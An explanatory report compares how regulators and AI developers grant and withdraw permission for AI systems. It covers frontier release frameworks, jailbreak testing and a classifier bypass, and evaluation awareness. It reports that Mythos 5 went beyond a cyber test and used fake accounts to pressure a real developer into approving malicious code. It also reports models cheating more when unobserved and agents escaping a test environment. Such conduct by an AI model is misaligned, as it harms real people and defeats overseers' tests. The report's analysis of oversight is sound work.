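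The suspension shows that a regulator that controls whether the cars may operate can withdraw permission quickly. But the DMV depended on Cruise for much of the evidence, and outsiders would also have struggled to judge the company's overall record. The institute counted 50 Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, but it could not calculate a crash rate without the company's mileage.

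### Comparing the permissions

| Case | Test resembles the use | Outcomes measured in people | Permission grows in stages | Permission can be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Yes, in primary care | Disease detected, but not sight saved | No, one authorisation for a narrow use | Yes, by the FDA |
| Swedish mammography | Yes, in routine screening | Cancers found and missed, but not deaths | Depends on the health service | Yes, if enough radiologists remain |
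| Doctronic in Utah | Not in the company's original study, but yes in the pilot | Mostly doctors' agreement so far | Yes, but with no published pass mark | Yes, at any time |
| Waymo in California | Yes, on the streets it has already driven | Yes, injuries and crashes | Yes, by area and type of service | Yes, as with Cruise |

Waymo and the Swedish trial have the best evidence about effects on people, and IDx-DR has the clearest link between a test and a defined use. Utah's permission has the weakest support, although its first phase was a reasonable way to gather evidence because a doctor still approved every renewal. Moving to the second phase would be much easier to justify if the independent evaluators checked patients' full records and the state published the error rate it would accept.

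In all four cases, the system could be used beyond its tested purpose, but authorities have more control over this in some cases than in others. Utah can forbid Doctronic to renew a drug that is not on its list, and California can keep a taxi service out of a city. The FDA has less control over a doctor who uses IDx-DR on the wrong patient. Waymo says its published comparison covers surface streets, so the comparison provides little evidence about driving on freeways, where the company began carrying the public in November 2025.

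Updates are harder to police because a new version may look the same to the user. American device makers need new clearance for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but since 2022 the FDA has been able to approve a plan for certain changes in advance. The maker can then make those changes without a full review of each one, provided the plan specifies how each will be tested. Waymo's 220 million miles were driven with many software versions, so a recent fault might not show in its average record for some time.

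Permission can also become harder to withdraw as people come to depend on a system. A hospital that hires fewer radiologists because AI has reduced their work cannot return to double reading within a week of discovering a problem. Patients who have given up their doctor's appointments because Doctronic renews their prescriptions would need another way to renew them. Before allowing a system to expand, regulators could require a plan for switching it off, including who would take over the work and how quickly they could start.

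## Safety tests and the release of the most capable AI models

Regulators decided whether clinics could buy IDx-DR and whether Cruise's cars could stay on the road. Developers of the most capable AI models usually decide for themselves whether to release a model, under rules they wrote.

### How a developer decides

Developers call these rules safety frameworks. Gallagher compares the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, and finds that they share a structure. As in the procedure the Frontier Model Forum describes, the company tests each new model against a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which it promises extra safeguards. If the model has crossed the threshold, the company adds those safeguards, records how much risk it thinks remains, and decides whether to release the model.

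Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold takes a lot of judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes one of the tests behind Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Teams used the model on two difficult scientific tasks, and 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. However, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its second biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what higher number would have crossed it.

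The company's senior managers normally make the final decision. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, the board can reverse it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, can request an outside review of a risk report but had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Outside evaluators can criticise a release but cannot block it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. The American government's regular review before release is voluntary, but officials have other legal powers and used one in June 2026.

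California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish a framework and follow it, but let them decide most of its content. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, about half an hour of Anthropic's revenue at the rate Gallagher gives.

A strict framework can also discourage a company from finding that its models are dangerous. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, later said that this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since competitors would have kept building. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. The company dropped the commitment in February 2026, which relieved some of the pressure but also removed the main way a bad result could have forced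 it to stop.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic's releases in the spring of 2026 are a good example of safeguards making a use possible. In April the company introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic limited access to a group of organisations that defend computer systems or run critical software.

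*The Safety Tests Are Breaking* points out that Anthropic's technical report called Mythos Preview the company's best-aligned model to date, meaning the one that best followed its developer's intentions, but also said it carried more risk than earlier models. Both can be true because a more capable model may fail less often and still do more damage when it fails.

Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. About nine weeks later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 for general use. Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, a new version for Glasswing members, but it had stronger safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had moved from judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient to releasing a model publicly.

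The most important new safeguards were classifiers, separate AI systems that check conversations for signs of misuse. If they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing product, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user receives a notice. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

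Several groups tested the result, and most looked for jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking an AI system into giving help that its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak enables a whole class of harmful behaviour.

| What they tested | Who tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks, with no attempt to evade the classifiers | Anthropic | Fable 5 made no progress |
| Universal jailbreaks, in a public bounty scheme | Outside researchers | None found in over 1,000 hours |
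| Single harmful requests, with and without 30 known jailbreak techniques | An unnamed partner | Fable 5 complied with none |
| Universal jailbreaks, in a brief first attempt | The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) | Progress towards one |
| Difficult software tasks | METR | No upper limit on ability established |

METR (2026) tested Mythos 5's abilities, not its safeguards. METR gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had evaluated had failed. METR thought the model probably could not yet fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Someone who read only that METR had tested the model before release might easily assume that METR had approved the safeguards.

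AISI's result was the least reassuring because its testers had made progress in very little time. If Anthropic had been required to wait for them to finish, it would probably have released Fable 5 later.

Anthropic had said in advance that it was waiting for the safeguards, so they probably led to the release. But it did not say how strong they had to be, and it judged for itself when they were strong enough.

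The safeguards restricted what ordinary users could get from the model but did not remove its hacking skills, so anyone who got past the classifiers could still use those skills. The safeguards also blocked legitimate requests, because a question about a software flaw can come from an attacker or from someone trying to fix it. Anthropic had Opus 4.8 answer most biology and chemistry requests until the company could make the classifiers more precise.

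*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research, and abandoned the policy by the day after launch when researchers accused the company of sabotage. Hidden limits could lead evaluators to mistake a restricted model for a weak one.

### The bypass and the second repair

Three days after the launch, the American government imposed export controls on both models, barring foreign nationals from using them. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and produce code for exploiting one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it shut the models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI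 Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

Anthropic replied that the bypass had revealed nothing special, because in its own tests several weaker models could find the same flaws and every model it tried could write the same exploit. The company had set its classifiers to block many harmless requests so that a small bypass would let through only those, and it thought Amazon's researchers had found such a bypass.

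Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. The figure applies only to that technique, not to attacks on Fable 5 in general. Anthropic says the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

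In this case, a repair seems to have come before a licence in the full legal sense, because the law had prohibited the use and officials then permitted it again. It is less clear that they did so because of the repair. CAISI apparently thought well of the old safeguards too, and Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Any of these may have influenced officials, or they may have come to see Amazon's finding as minor.

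Neither side had a rule for deciding how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The rule would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily other people could discover it.

### What the model did in a later test

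Fable 5's safeguards were mainly meant to stop people from misusing the model. In July, AISI found a different danger while testing Mythos 5's hacking skills with internet access and without those safeguards. The model was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, but Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

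At launch, Anthropic had reported that its automated assessment found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of Opus 4.8. Such behaviour includes deceiving people or helping a user do harm. The assessment may have been accurate for the scenarios it covered, but it gave little warning of what the model would do in AISI's test.

### METR's review of the risk report

Anthropic published a 186-page risk report in August, covering its models up to mid-July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on it, notes that the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company also revised an earlier judgement about chemical and biological weapons after discovering that one of its classifiers had a gap for eleven months. The earlier judgement had relied on a safeguard that was not fully working, though Anthropic deserves credit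 for disclosing the gap.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines several claims to make its case. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as skill at doing harm unnoticed, and that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment. It also argues that safeguards would probably prevent most kinds of misaligned behaviour from leading to catastrophe.

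METR's staff published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

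Anthropic could truthfully tell customers that METR agrees the risk from its models is low, and a campaigner could truthfully say that METR calls Anthropic's evidence far from adequate. Neither statement includes the reason for METR's agreement, which is what a buyer or an official most needs to know. If the risk is low because the models are not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, each more capable model weakens the conclusion, even if Anthropic's safety work stays just as good. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 less than three weeks after the review, so even a wholly favourable review of the July models would have provided little information about the newest one.

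Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but they say that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Examples omitted from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only that version would probably be more reassured than the reviewers were.

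METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about the danger of AI automating research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers a February report, METR thought Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

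Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3, and objects that the company still did not treat Mythos 5.2 as crossing the threshold. Outsiders cannot easily settle the argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.

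### When a model suspects a test

Passing a safety test is evidence about ordinary use only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives reason to doubt that it does. In 96 per cent of cases in one test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being evaluated.

Suppose that a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and otherwise misbehaves at a fixed rate. Evaluators run it 500 times. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of the runs, only 20 runs tell them anything about how it behaves unobserved. The chance that they see no misbehaviour at all is:

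| Rate of misbehaviour when it suspects nothing | If it never suspects a test | If it suspects one in 96% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Practically zero | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | 82% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 98% |

For a model that misbehaves once in 100 tasks, a clean result goes from strong evidence that the model is problem-free to almost no evidence. This case is deliberately pessimistic, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and may act no differently even if it does.

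There is still little evidence on how much models change their behaviour when they suspect they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single environment.

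Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside the model. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, investigators examined Mythos 5.2's internal workings during an automated audit. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, they linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic barely indicates whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers know the result needs correcting but not in which direction.

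It may well need correcting in both. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. So a model can behave worse because it assumes nothing is real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such failures as important evidence even if they seem to happen only in tests, and the July incident is a good argument for their advice.

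Improvements in behaviour are also hard to interpret when a model may suspect it is being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. AISI had the same problem earlier with Mythos Preview. The model never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI could not rule out that it was behaving well because it recognised the evaluation.

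### Thresholds under pressure

Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' safety promises and wants stricter rules. Gallagher describes two cases in which a company seems to have stretched its framework to allow a release.

In August 2025, xAI published a fuller version of its safety framework, in which it said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK. This test measures whether a model will say things it otherwise treats as false when given a reason to. A week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

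This explanation has some merit, since a programmer may care less than other users about how a model answers questions designed to provoke lies. But Gallagher replies that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on its own, as coding models do. xAI also gave this explanation after the model had already exceeded the limit. It could easily have written an exception for coding models into the framework beforehand, which would have been much more convincing.

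xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 per cent. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate" but also places it just below the threshold, so it must be the rate of lying. It is reminiscent of the pollution readings in Gujarat that fell just inside the legal limit. A single score is not a cluster, however, and xAI may simply have improved the model until it passed, as a threshold is supposed to encourage.

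In the other case, Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that further safety evaluations by Google had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documents. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this model all along.

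The jump in the score looks like a material increase in performance, whichever underlying model produced it, so the old evaluations seem insufficient. But Google says it did not rely on them alone. If so, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the update without giving the public a way to check. The evidence against Google is therefore weaker than the evidence against xAI, whose published score was above its published limit.

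OpenAI had a similar dispute that month over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI said its framework was worded ambiguously and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. In all three disputes, the company that wanted to release the model also had the final say on what the rule meant.

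### Models held back and flaws fixed

The same companies have also slowed down in response to tests. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, although it could have sold the model widely. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after the misalignment incidents of the summer.

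Government testers have also helped fix flaws, including some they found before release. The UK government says developers use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards. In an earlier statement, it reported that AISI's testers had needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

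Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies reportedly have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the insiders think this can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

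The report relies on insiders' views and does not establish how dangerous the models are. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety tests at these companies always end in approval. If staff can see that a model is unsafe and the company does not release it, the tests have prevented its public use, at least for now.

### Use inside the company

A developer can use an unreleased model to write software, run experiments and help train its successor, often giving it more access than any customer would allow. A release test may not cover these uses. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had escaped from a test environment, so a stricter release decision would not necessarily have stopped them.

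Anthropic argues in its risk report that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use. Suppose a model fails its release test because nobody can rule out that it would tamper with computer systems. Giving it only to the company's own engineers protects customers but may put the model where tampering would do the most harm. In response to Axios, Anthropic likewise said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

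Companies can test for this separately. Anthropic's risk report describes a review before internal deployment and monitoring of how staff use the models. However, Mowshowitz's list of the report's disclosures includes an instance of unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Outsiders have also begun to assess these risks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, whether or not the companies planned to release them.

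Regular outside checks of internal use would require evaluators to be present long before a release. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a proposal in the House of Representatives that would require leading developers to let evaluators into their development process. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour unless somebody also has the power to make the company fix what they find. This power would matter even more for internal use, because customers have no chance to refuse a model that is not offered to them.

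Cotra has a more basic worry, that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at the tests.
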